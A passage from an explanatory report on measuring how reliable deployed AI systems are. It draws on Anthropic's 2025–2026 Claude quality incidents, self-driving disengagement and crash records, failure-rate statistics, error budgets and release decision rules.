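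To see how much the first two reasons matter, suppose a misrouted request succeeded 75% of the time instead of 95%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score would fall by only 0.16 points, and a planned test would need about 116,000 graded responses to detect the drop. With 16% misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and about 340 responses would be enough. Random grading of live traffic could therefore have caught the bug at its peak but hardly at its start. Comparing answers from the two types of server could have caught it earlier, because that would have measured the whole 20-point difference.

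Anthropic's remedies fit this reasoning. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, and began work on better tools for investigating users' reports.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

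The next spring, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The changes also affected a toolkit for building agents and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but not the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and at high effort Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed to have frozen. Users could turn the effort back up, but most kept the default, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April after complaints.

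On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug affected the same two models until 10 April.

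On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before the user's request. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Coding quality fell on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and the newly released Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The first two problems overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after the second ended. Because each affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

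The existing evaluations failed in a different way for each change. Anthropic had measured the effect of lower effort before release and found slightly worse results and much shorter waits. It accepted the trade-off but misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality.

The deletion bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a benchmark that ran each task without a break would never trigger it. It got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product themselves. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from engineers who were trying to reproduce it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

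Anthropic tested the prompt change internally for several weeks and saw no drop in the evaluations it had chosen. It ran a broader set only afterwards, while removing the prompt's lines one at a time. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that was a fall from 80% to 77%, a planned test would need about 1,100 tasks to detect it reliably, and tasks where short answers do no harm wouldn't reveal it at all.

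Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. It also promised a trial period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. It reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

#### Users' own analyses

Some users had tried to measure the decline themselves. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit that Stella Laurenzo published on GitHub, covering 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's report doesn't verify all of her claims, but it explains symptoms close to the ones she described.

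An audit like this improves on Anthropic's evaluations by using long, real sessions, including any that sat idle. But it measures behaviour rather than success, and a change in the kind of work could produce a similar pattern. To tell a change in quality from a change in the work, the auditor would have to grade and compare results on similar tasks from before and after.

The sharpest dispute was over Anthropic's motive. Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?* reports that users suspected the company of lowering quality to save money. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the models themselves had not become worse. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the fault lay in the surrounding product and concluded that the complaints were based on real problems. The users were right that quality had fallen, and one cause was a deliberate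 trade of quality for speed, which Anthropic had announced within the product. None of these accounts offers evidence that Anthropic secretly tried to cut costs.

### Time to detect and time to recover

Time to detect runs from the moment quality falls to the first signal of a problem. Time to recover usually runs from the moment a responsible person learns of the problem until quality is back to normal. In *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services*, a draft proposal for internet engineers, Gaikwad (2026) warns that companies use the same abbreviations for different intervals. MTTR, for example, can stand for mean time to repair, recover, restore, resolve or respond. Gaikwad recommends naming the start and end of every interval instead.

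The six Claude problems show how much the choice can matter.

| Problem | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Nonsensical tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
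| Limits on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The first problem lasted 30 days if it ended with Anthropic's routing fix on 4 September, or 44 if it ended when the company finished applying that fix on Amazon's service on 18 September. Much of the delay came after the first complaints, while the company was working out whether they reflected a real fall in quality. A problem that produces error messages is far easier to recognise. Anthropic's incident log *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) shows that on 27 November the company reported the cause of a rise in failed requests at 10:34 and a fix at 10:40.

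The interval before the first signal is the hardest to measure because nobody is looking for the problem yet, and the owner may have deleted the relevant logs by the time anyone looks. Gaikwad recommends reporting this interval as "undetermined" if the owner can't reconstruct it. Leaving it out could make a service whose owner took a month to notice a problem look as good as one whose owner noticed immediately. If the owner kept answers from before the first complaint, grading them can help date the change.

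Averages over several incidents are also biased because they include only the incidents that somebody noticed. An owner who stops looking for subtle problems may report shorter recovery times, since only the obvious ones are recorded.

These intervals supply the numbers for a model of degraded states. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, divides recovery into the time to detect a fault, choose a response and carry it out. If good periods last G days on average and bad ones last B, the long-run share of good time is

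G / (G + B).

Or's paper tests the measures only in simulation, and its definitions show how easily the intervals get confused. Its formula measures time from when the system detects the fault, but its breakdown of the total includes the time spent detecting it. For the model of degraded states, B has to start when quality falls and include the time before the fall is detected.

In the earlier example of an assistant with good and bad days, good spells last 50 days and bad spells last 5.6, so 10% of days are bad in the long run. Detecting each problem two days sooner would lower that to 6.6%. If the owner measured time to recover only from when somebody learned of the problem, the reported time would stay the same.

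A model with a single degraded state may be too simple for a real incident. Claude's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks and then up to 16% for several days, so a model of it needs at least two degraded states. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss the first. If the owner's records count those first weeks as normal, the model will underestimate how often problems begin and how long they last.

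## Estimating failure rates from field records

An evaluator estimates a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by exposure, such as the number of tool calls. If an agent's log contains 10 failures for January and 15 for February, the agent may have become worse or people may have used it more. Suppose it made 50,000 tool calls in January and 100,000 in February. Failures then rose by half, but the failure rate fell from 0.20 to 0.15 per 1,000 calls.

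The unit of exposure should be an opportunity to fail. For unauthorised refunds, the natural unit is a refund request. Dividing by all requests would make the rate fall whenever customers asked more questions about opening hours, even if the agent handled refunds no better than before.

### What a usable record contains

Pan and colleagues recommend defining in advance what counts as a failure and logging each failure with its severity, the exposure, the system's version and any corrective action. A record for an agent that issues refunds might look like this.

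| Field | Example | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | Any refund above the agent's limit | To know that staff counted the same thing all year |
| Severity | Amount lost | To separate small mistakes from costly ones |
| Exposure | Refund requests per day | To calculate a rate |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and permissions | To compare one version with another |
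| Context | Language, type of product, length of session | To allow for a change in the operational profile |
| Repair | What changed after the failure, and when | To check whether the repair worked |

The record also has to include sessions in which nothing went wrong. An owner who saves details only of failed sessions can't tell whether long sessions fail more often, because nobody counted the long sessions that succeeded.

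### Models of repeated failures

A deployed system usually resumes operating after a failure, so it can fail many times. Statisticians describe records of repeated failures with recurrent-event models. The simplest is a Poisson process with a constant rate λ, in which failures occur independently and the expected number over an exposure x is λx. With N failures, the estimated rate is N/x and its standard error is √N/x. For example, 16 failures in 80,000 tool calls give a rate of 0.20 per 1,000 calls, with a standard error of 0.05.

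The rate can also change over time. A common model for month t is

expected failures = x_t × e^(α + βt),

where x_t is the month's exposure. The rate then changes by the same percentage every month. If β is −0.05, it falls by about 5% a month.

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean, so a month with nine expected failures has a standard deviation of three. Real counts often vary more than this, because one faulty release or one month of unusually hard work can cause many failures together. This extra variation is called overdispersion, and the evaluator can measure it with

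φ = Σ [(y − μ)²/μ] / (number of months − number of fitted parameters),

where y is the number of failures in a month and μ is the number the model predicts. A φ near 1 is consistent with a Poisson model. A larger φ means that the ordinary standard errors are too small, and the usual correction is to multiply them by √φ.

Reliability growth is a fall in the failure rate as engineers find and repair faults. A model published by Musa and Okumoto in 1984 sets the rate at

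λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt),

where λ₀ is the starting rate and θ determines how fast it falls. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, which fits the tendency of the most troublesome faults to appear first. But the rate in this model can never rise, so it suits repairs that always help.

An update to an AI service can also make it worse. Pan and colleagues treat every update as a repair and compare failures before and after it. An evaluator can make the same comparison by estimating a separate failure rate for each version. Suppose a service has 30 failures in 100,000 tasks before an update and 18 in 100,000 after it. The rate has fallen by 40%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 66% fall to an 8% rise. If φ is 2, it runs from a 74% fall to a 37% rise. The owner would need to observe the new version for longer before concluding that the update helped.

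### 479 disengagements in California

Pan and colleagues demonstrate these methods on records from self-driving cars. California required companies that tested such cars on public roads to report their mileage and disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver took over for safety. The data cover 479 disengagements reported by four developers, Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, between December 2017 and November 2019. They are too old to show how today's cars perform, but few other public field records include a measure of exposure such as mileage.

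The analysis added up each manufacturer's disengagements by month and fitted the monthly trend model above, with miles as the exposure. The mileage totals in the table come from *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021). The intervals are calculated from the corrected standard errors.

| | Waymo | Cruise | Pony AI | Zoox |
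|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 224 | 154 | 43 | 58 |
| Miles | 2,710,000 | 1,279,000 | 191,000 | 98,000 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.225 | 0.593 |
| Monthly trend, β | −0.021 | −0.072 | −0.146 | +0.008 |
| Overdispersion, φ | 2.03 | 1.09 | 2.99 | 1.12 |
| Corrected standard error of β | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| Monthly change in the rate | −2.1% | −7.0% | −13.6% | +0.8% |
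| 95% interval for that change | −5.1% to +1.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | −20.4% to −6.2% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, at seven times Waymo's rate per mile.

Waymo's failure rate appears to fall by about 2% a month. With the Poisson standard error of 0.011, the evidence for an improvement falls just short of the usual 95% standard. But Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance a Poisson model allows, so the standard error must be multiplied by √2.03, which gives 0.016. From the first month to the last, the rate fell by an estimated 38%, with an interval from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement after the correction, and Zoox shows no clear trend.

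The correction widens the intervals without explaining the extra variation, which could come from software releases, new routes or changes in the fleet. It also treats months as independent. If bad months tended to follow one another, even the corrected intervals would be too narrow.

#### The same cars, one by one

Jie Min, Hong and colleagues had already analysed these records car by car in a 2022 paper in a statistics journal. They gave each of the 482 cars its own daily exposure and assumed that all of a manufacturer's cars shared one rate per mile, which could change over time. They then tested whether some cars disengaged more often than others after allowing for mileage, and found little sign of this for any manufacturer. Differences between cars are therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's overdispersion.

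The study gives a more favourable account of Waymo's record, reporting falling rates for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI, a constant rate for Zoox and an overall improvement in reliability. But the three standard growth curves it used all imply a rate that falls or stays constant in the long run. Waymo's best-fitting curve, calculated from the published parameters, starts at about 0.08 disengagements per 1,000 miles, rises to 0.09 after eight months and ends at 0.06.

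Hong and colleagues also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that can follow ups and downs in the rate. By the Akaike information criterion, the spline was much better than the best growth curve for Waymo and Pony AI but about equally good for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo and Pony AI are also the two manufacturers with a high φ, so both analyses found the same irregularity. The totals alone can't show whether it is real change in the rate, as the spline assumes, or noise around a steady trend, as the monthly model assumes.

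Pony AI's improvement should also be interpreted with some caution. Its fitted rate fell from about 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 0.1, but for roughly the first 200 days all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day.

### What compliance data can support

Even a precise disengagement rate may not measure how well a car drives. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people often compare systems using data that were collected for regulation or monitoring and not designed for comparison. They note that California's motor vehicle department describes the disengagement reports as records of individual companies' testing rather than a comparison between companies.

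One problem is that disengagement counts depend on the driver's judgment as well as the software. A test driver takes over when continuing seems unsafe, so a company that tells its drivers to intervene early can report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its software is better. The counts also omit dangerous behaviour that the driver doesn't notice.

Companies also test on different routes. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where driving is harder than on a quiet suburban road. Dividing by miles corrects for the amount of driving but not for its difficulty, so a company with harder routes can have a worse rate even if its software is just as good. A harder mix of requests can affect an assistant's rate in the same way.

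Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators state the claim first, then check whether the data can support it. Their "evaluation contract" specifies the capability, the exposure, the conditions to which the claim applies, how events enter the record, and who controls the data and the choice of comparison. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate how much any of these problems distorted the California figures.

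By this standard, disengagement reports can help a regulator follow one company's testing and find recurring causes of trouble. They can support a claim that a company's disengagements per mile fell, as Cruise's did. To conclude that the company's software improved, an evaluator would also need evidence that its routes and instructions to drivers stayed much the same. The reports can't support a ranking of companies by safety. Comparisons over time must also account for rule changes, since California recently expanded its reporting requirements.

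### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crashes are closer to the outcome people care about, and they depend less on a test driver's judgment. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Espeland (2026) presents these data in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* and notes that the statistics are descriptive and are not claims about safety.

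The reports need a lot of preparation before analysis. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct crashes within the study's scope. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. For 2021 to 2024, selecting only the "None" entries gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Including remote operators adds 120 crashes, none of them Waymo's.

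Towing can also be a misleading sign of severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 for the other party's vehicle. Jang attributes the difference to fleet owners' practice of towing any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. An evaluator who treated every tow as a sign of a serious crash would therefore overstate the severity of the fleet's crashes.

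Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which few companies publish. Waymo researchers used the company's own figures in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), which compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. At intersections, crashes between vehicles that caused an injury were 96% less frequent for Waymo (95% interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%).

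The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, independently compared driverless cars with human drivers. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, while driverless fleets must report many of them, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to account for this difference in *Rise of the machines*. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, they took 736 crashes of automated vehicles and kept the 22% that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had supplied its mileage.

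Collision Repair Mag reports the study's counts as 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving. The table compares the study with the figures Waymo publishes on its website, which run to June 2026.

| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: crashes with any injury | Waymo: crashes with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
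| Driverless miles | almost 50 million | 271.3 million | 271.3 million |
| Driverless rate per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Human rate per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Reduction | 68% | 82% | 95% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 60% to 76% | 79% to 85% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation on the driverless crash counts and treat the human rate as known. This is reasonable with respect to chance error, because the human rates are based on far more driving. The serious-injury result is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but 58 would be expected at the human rate, so the interval is still well above zero.

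Results for single cities can be much less certain. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would change the result by nearly half.

The choice of benchmark can change the result far more than chance does. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was 0.67 per million miles, 90% below the local human benchmark of 6.71. Against Phoenix's benchmark of 1.95, the same rate would be only 66% lower. Waymo therefore compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without that adjustment,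 the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

A failure rate also depends on the unit counted. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so it should use the vehicle rate as its benchmark. A fleet that crashed as often as everyone else would look over 70% worse if it were compared with the crash rate instead.

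Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on similar city streets. They exclude freeways and include no places with much snow. Waymo also combines all its driverless miles, so its rates describe a series of software versions rather than the current one. It doesn't yet report deaths separately because 271 million miles are too few for a reliable comparison, as Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation would suggest.

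The IIHS study is more independent than Waymo's own research, but it still relies on the company's mileage data. Lin and colleagues consider this a general problem, because the organisation with the best evidence often has the greatest interest in the result. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for companies that publish no mileage.

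### Records for language-model agents

Language-model agents have no public equivalent of the California mileage reports. According to Pan and colleagues, no public repository yet records agents' failures over time together with exposure, versions and operating conditions. In their review of evidence about agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) find that companies' product records typically lack complete denominators and that published benchmarks tend to miss incidents that emerge over long use.

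Companies sometimes release part of the data needed to estimate a failure rate. In its account of its 2025 serving bugs, Anthropic gave the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, but not how many of those requests got a bad answer. A system's owner can estimate the rate more easily than an outsider, because the service's logs already contain the number of requests or tool calls. The owner usually still needs a consistent definition of failure and a way to find failures that nobody reports.

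Public incident databases collect cases from news stories and other reports. They can show that a kind of failure is possible, suggest its causes and provide ideas for tests. The number of confirmed cases is also a lower bound on the number that have occurred. But an increase in recorded cases may reflect more use or more attention from journalists, and a product with no recorded cases may have few users.

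Dividing an incident count by a convenient measure of use may give a misleading rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. The raw count rose slightly over time and the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was distinguishable from zero. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, but the incidents came from several jurisdictions, not just California. The database also includes near misses and software anomalies that human drivers would never report to the police. The paper therefore warns against comparing the rate directly with human crash rates.

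The mix of cases in an incident database can mislead too. Suppose journalists report half of the incidents in which an agent deletes a company's database, but only 1 in 1,000 of those in which it quotes a customer the wrong price. Ten reported cases of each would then represent 20 deletions and 10,000 wrong price quotes.

The mix of crash types is more informative where reporting is compulsory. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share, depending on how the analysis defined a reportable crash. But the comparison doesn't give a crash rate. If a driverless fleet's share of single-vehicle crashes were half the human share but the fleet crashed three times as often per mile, it would have 1.5 times as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers.

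Differences in use can also distort how severe crashes appear. In one of Jang's comparisons, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. But about half of the driverless cars had no passengers. When the driverless cars did have passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

Jang also used a partial substitute for mileage called quasi-induced exposure. It treats the front car in a rear-end crash as a random sample of the traffic, so the number of times a fleet's cars are hit from behind indicates how much they drive. Human drivers as a whole hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind. Driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, with a 95% interval from 5 to 23. The method would exaggerate the difference if driverless cars braked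 abruptly and so got hit more often, although Jang found no sign of this in the data.

An outside evaluator could try something similar with agents, using an event whose frequency depends on how much an agent is used but not on its skill. Network time-outs might work if every agent used the same tools. But an agent that made more unnecessary calls than another would also have more time-outs, so its failure rate would look too low.

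## Deciding from the distribution

After estimating a failure rate or a quality distribution, a system's owner still has to decide whether to release the system, restrict its use, roll it back or choose another. To decide, the owner needs a limit on failures or poor quality, set before the results come in, and a rule for how sure they must be that the system meets it.

### Acceptance rules

Suppose an assistant's owner requires at least 95% of answers to be acceptable and has 1,000 graded answers. The simplest rule is to release the assistant if its observed score is at least 95%, which allows up to 50 errors. A stricter rule is to release it only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the score is at least 95%, which allows up to 38. The table shows how often each rule would release assistants of different quality.

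| True score | Released if the observed score is at least 95% | Released if the lower bound is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 10% | under 1% |
| 95% | 54% | 4% |
| 96% | 95% | 41% |
| 97% | over 99% | 94% |

The stricter rule almost never releases an inadequate assistant, but more often than not it holds back an assistant whose true score is 96%. Grading more answers reduces both kinds of error. With 10,000 graded answers, the stricter rule would release that assistant more than 99% of the time.

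The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let P be the probability that the assistant is inadequate. Releasing it costs P × C_release on average, where C_release is the cost of releasing an inadequate system, and holding it back costs (1 − P) × C_delay, where C_delay is the cost of delaying a good one. Releasing is therefore cheaper if

P < C_delay / (C_delay + C_release).

If a bad release costs $190,000 and a needless delay costs $10,000, releasing is the better choice only when P, the probability that the release is bad, is below 5%. The customary 95% confidence level therefore roughly suits an owner for whom a bad release is 19 times as costly as a needless delay. It is only a rough match because a confidence bound doesn't account for what the owner knew before the test.

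By the same calculation, it is usually worth rolling back an update on much weaker evidence. If a needless rollback costs $2,000 and another day with a bad version costs $20,000, the owner should roll back as soon as the probability that the new version is worse exceeds 9%, rather than wait for 95% confidence.

An owner can also limit a system to the uses where it meets the standard. The phone company whose assistant scored 94% on typed requests and 70% on spoken ones could release it for typed requests only.

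#### Rules on a lower quantile

An owner may want to apply the limit to a lower quantile of runs, users or months instead of the average. This rule would have rejected the mine configuration that passed a test on its average even though its training often collapsed.

The owner needs at least 59 independent observations to use the lowest one as a 95% lower confidence bound on the 5% quantile. With fewer, the chance that all n observations lie above the quantile, 0.95ⁿ, exceeds 5%. With 93 observations, the owner can use the second-lowest value instead.

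Doing 59 training runs or test sessions is often practical, but collecting 59 monthly measurements takes nearly five years. Even a bound on the 10% quantile of monthly quality would take 29 months. The owner of a new service therefore has to apply such a rule to runs, sessions or users, or rely on a model of how good and bad days follow one another.

Platte and colleagues applied a quantile rule to their models for finding a position in a mine. The rule allows a release only if the 5% quantile of precision across repeated trainings is more than k times the chance level, and they tried k = 5 and k = 10. For the test 34 months later, the rule also limits how often a model may predict a closed location. Random guessing would do so in 55.8% of predictions, and the 95% quantile of the models' rate had to stay below half of that.

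| Test in the silver mine | 5% quantile | Ten times chance |
|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.949 | 0.105 |
| New person | 0.654 | 0.105 |
| 34 months later | 0.392 | 0.238 |

All three passed at both levels, and the models in the last test also met the limit on closed locations, with a 95% quantile of 19.8%. The worst run in that test scored 0.381, which was still above the threshold. When a neighbouring section also counted as correct, the 5% quantile was only 3.8 times what guessing would achieve, which would have failed at k = 5. Platte and colleagues treat that measure as descriptive and give no verdict on it.

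A multiple of chance is a weak standard for a system that people depend on. With 42 locations, a model could pass at k = 10 with an average precision of only 24%. Platte and colleagues let the owner choose k, but the owner would do better to start from the precision that a rescue requires.

### Service level objectives and error budgets

Once a system is in use, its owner needs a rule that applies continuously, and site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large online services, provides one. A service level indicator measures the share of events that succeed, and a service level objective (SLO) sets a target for that share over a stated period. Google usually sets quarterly availability targets and tracks them weekly or even daily, according to its *Embracing Risk*. The tolerable risk is typically part of the product's definition in safety-critical systems, but Google's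 engineers have to work it out with the product's owners.

The error budget is the number of failures that the target allows. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* gives the formula:

error budget = (1 − target) × eligible events in the period.

A target of 99% acceptable answers on a million monthly requests leaves a budget of 10,000 bad ones. The burn rate is how fast failures use up this budget, and at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly until the end of the period. If 5% of answers are bad instead of 1%, the burn rate is 5 and a 30-day budget runs out in six days. A common policy is then to stop all releases except repairs until the service is back within budget.

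Burn rates can reveal problems that simpler alarms miss. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alarm that requires ten minutes of continuous errors never goes off, although each failure uses almost 12% of the 30-day budget.

Budgets also help owners choose between projects. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, for example, compares automating rollbacks with moving to a replicated data store by their estimated effect on the budget. Suppose the assistant with a million requests has one update a month that raises its share of bad answers from 1% to 5% for three days. Automatic rollback that cut this to one day would prevent about 2,700 bad answers. Better search that lowered the usual share from 1% to 0.9% would prevent about 1,000, so automatic rollback should come first.

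#### Counting bad answers

Software can count failed requests because a server usually returns an error code for each one, but people have to grade answers to find the bad ones, and they can grade only a sample. If they grade 200 answers a day and find 60 bad ones in a 30-day month, the estimate is 10,000 bad answers out of a million. The 95% interval runs from about 7,500 to 12,500, so the owner can't tell whether the service has stayed within its budget.

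An AI grader could check all million answers, but its mistakes would also count against the budget. If it wrongly rejected only 1% of good answers, it would report about 9,900 false failures.

A small sample can still reveal a high burn rate. In a daily sample of 200 answers, about two will be bad at the allowed rate and about ten at five times that rate. An alarm set at six or more bad answers would go off on 94% of days at the higher rate, but only about once in 60 days at the allowed rate. One day at the higher rate uses a sixth of the monthly budget, so the owner would usually have most of it left when the alarm went off.

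#### Separate budgets

Each class of severity needs its own budget. Under a single budget of 10,000 failures, an assistant could give 9,990 badly formatted answers and delete ten customers' records without exceeding the limit, and a team that fixed 1,000 formatting errors would gain room for 1,000 more deletions. Groups of users also need their own budgets, because an assistant that failed on every request in Welsh would stay within the overall budget if Welsh made up less than 1% of use.

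Burn rates are of little use for the most severe class of failures. If the limit is one deletion per million requests, a service exactly at that limit has a 63% chance of at least one deletion in a month with a million requests, so a single deletion is weak evidence that the rate is too high. It is better to investigate every case, suspend the permission that made it possible, and estimate the rate over a much longer period.

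### When two systems' curves cross

Choosing between systems is easy if one of them is better throughout the distribution. Economists call this stochastic dominance. For quality scores X and Y, X has first-order dominance over Y if

P(X ≤ s) ≤ P(Y ≤ s) for every score s,

with a strict inequality for at least one s. Every quantile of X is then at least as high as the same quantile of Y, so anyone who prefers higher scores should choose X.

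Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. It holds if X's average shortfall below any threshold is no larger than Y's:

E[max(s − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(s − Y, 0)] for every s,

again with a strict inequality somewhere. X's CVaR is then at least as good as Y's for every worst share. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk should choose X.

Suppose three assistants have the following monthly scores.

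| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse half of months | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Better half of months | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| Mean | 93% | 92% | 93% |

H first-order dominates G because it is never worse and is better half the time. H only second-order dominates F, which has the same mean but a wider spread. The cumulative curves of H and F cross because F is worse than H in bad months and better in good ones.

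The curves of F and G cross too, but neither assistant dominates the other in either sense. F has the higher mean, while G never falls to 88%. The choice depends on how much the owner dislikes bad months. Suppose the owner subtracts an extra w points from a month's score for each point it falls below 90%. F is two points below 90% in half of its months, an average shortfall of one point, so its value is 93 − w, compared with 92 for G. F is better if w is less than 1, and G is better if w is more than 1. The earlier choice between a steady assistant and one with degraded days was of this kind.

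*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Apoorva Nitsure and colleagues at IBM, 2024) ranks models by both kinds of dominance. The method combines several metrics into one score per answer, compares the models' distributions of that score, and uses resampling to check whether a difference could be due to chance. The researchers used it to compare how far models drift from instructions and how toxic their output is.

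If each answer scores only 0 or 1, the system with the higher average always dominates, so testing for dominance adds nothing to comparing averages unless the evaluator uses graded scores or groups the results by user or period. Two assistants can also have identical distributions across users but serve different people badly, so switching from one to the other could harm a group that was well served before.

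### One number or several

A buyer who has to choose among 20 systems can't easily compare 20 distributions. A single number for each system gives a complete ranking, takes less work to produce and explain, and gives a development team a clear goal. If everyone agrees on the metric in advance, a seller also can't pick whichever one makes its system look best.

Raising the average can be the wrong goal. The assistant that resolved 97% of billing questions and 85% of technical ones received four billing questions for every technical one. Raising its billing score by one point adds 0.8 points to the average, while raising its technical score by three points adds 0.6. A team with a target for the average would therefore work on billing questions, although the assistant fails five times as often on technical ones.

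A combined score also depends on weights that users may not agree with. If one agent scores 0.90 for consistency and 0.60 for robustness, and another scores 0.70 and 0.85, the second has the higher average (0.775 against 0.75). Counting consistency twice puts the first ahead, at 0.80 against 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint outside their overall score, and a reasonable compromise is to extend that approach. An owner can first exclude every system that breaks a limit on severe failures, worst-group quality or a lower quantile, then rank the remaining acceptable systems by one number.

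### When a person checks every output

A system needs to be less reliable if a person checks its output before anyone acts on it. If the owner will accept a share t of wrong answers after review, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the system's own error rate can be as high as

t / (1 − c).

If we can tolerate uncaught errors in at most 0.5% of outputs, the system can be wrong 5% of the time when the reviewer catches 90% of errors, but only 1% of the time when the reviewer catches half.

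The owner should measure c rather than assume it, for example by planting known errors among the answers under review. If a reviewer catches 27 of 30, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%, so an assistant with a 5% error rate would deliver between 0.2% and 1.3% wrong answers. Reviewers may also become less attentive as errors get rarer, and the errors they miss may be the most convincing ones. For an agent, the review has to happen before any irreversible action.

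Improving the system can lead to more errors reaching users. Suppose an error costs $50, a review costs $1 and the reviewer catches 90% of errors. At a 5% error rate, each review saves an average of $2.25, more than it costs, and 0.5% of the answers users receive are wrong. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, each review saves only $0.45, so the owner has a reason to stop reviewing. The share of wrong answers users receive then doubles to 1%. The owner should therefore set a limit on the error rate in the answers users receive, and use that limit to decide whether to review.

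### What official texts require

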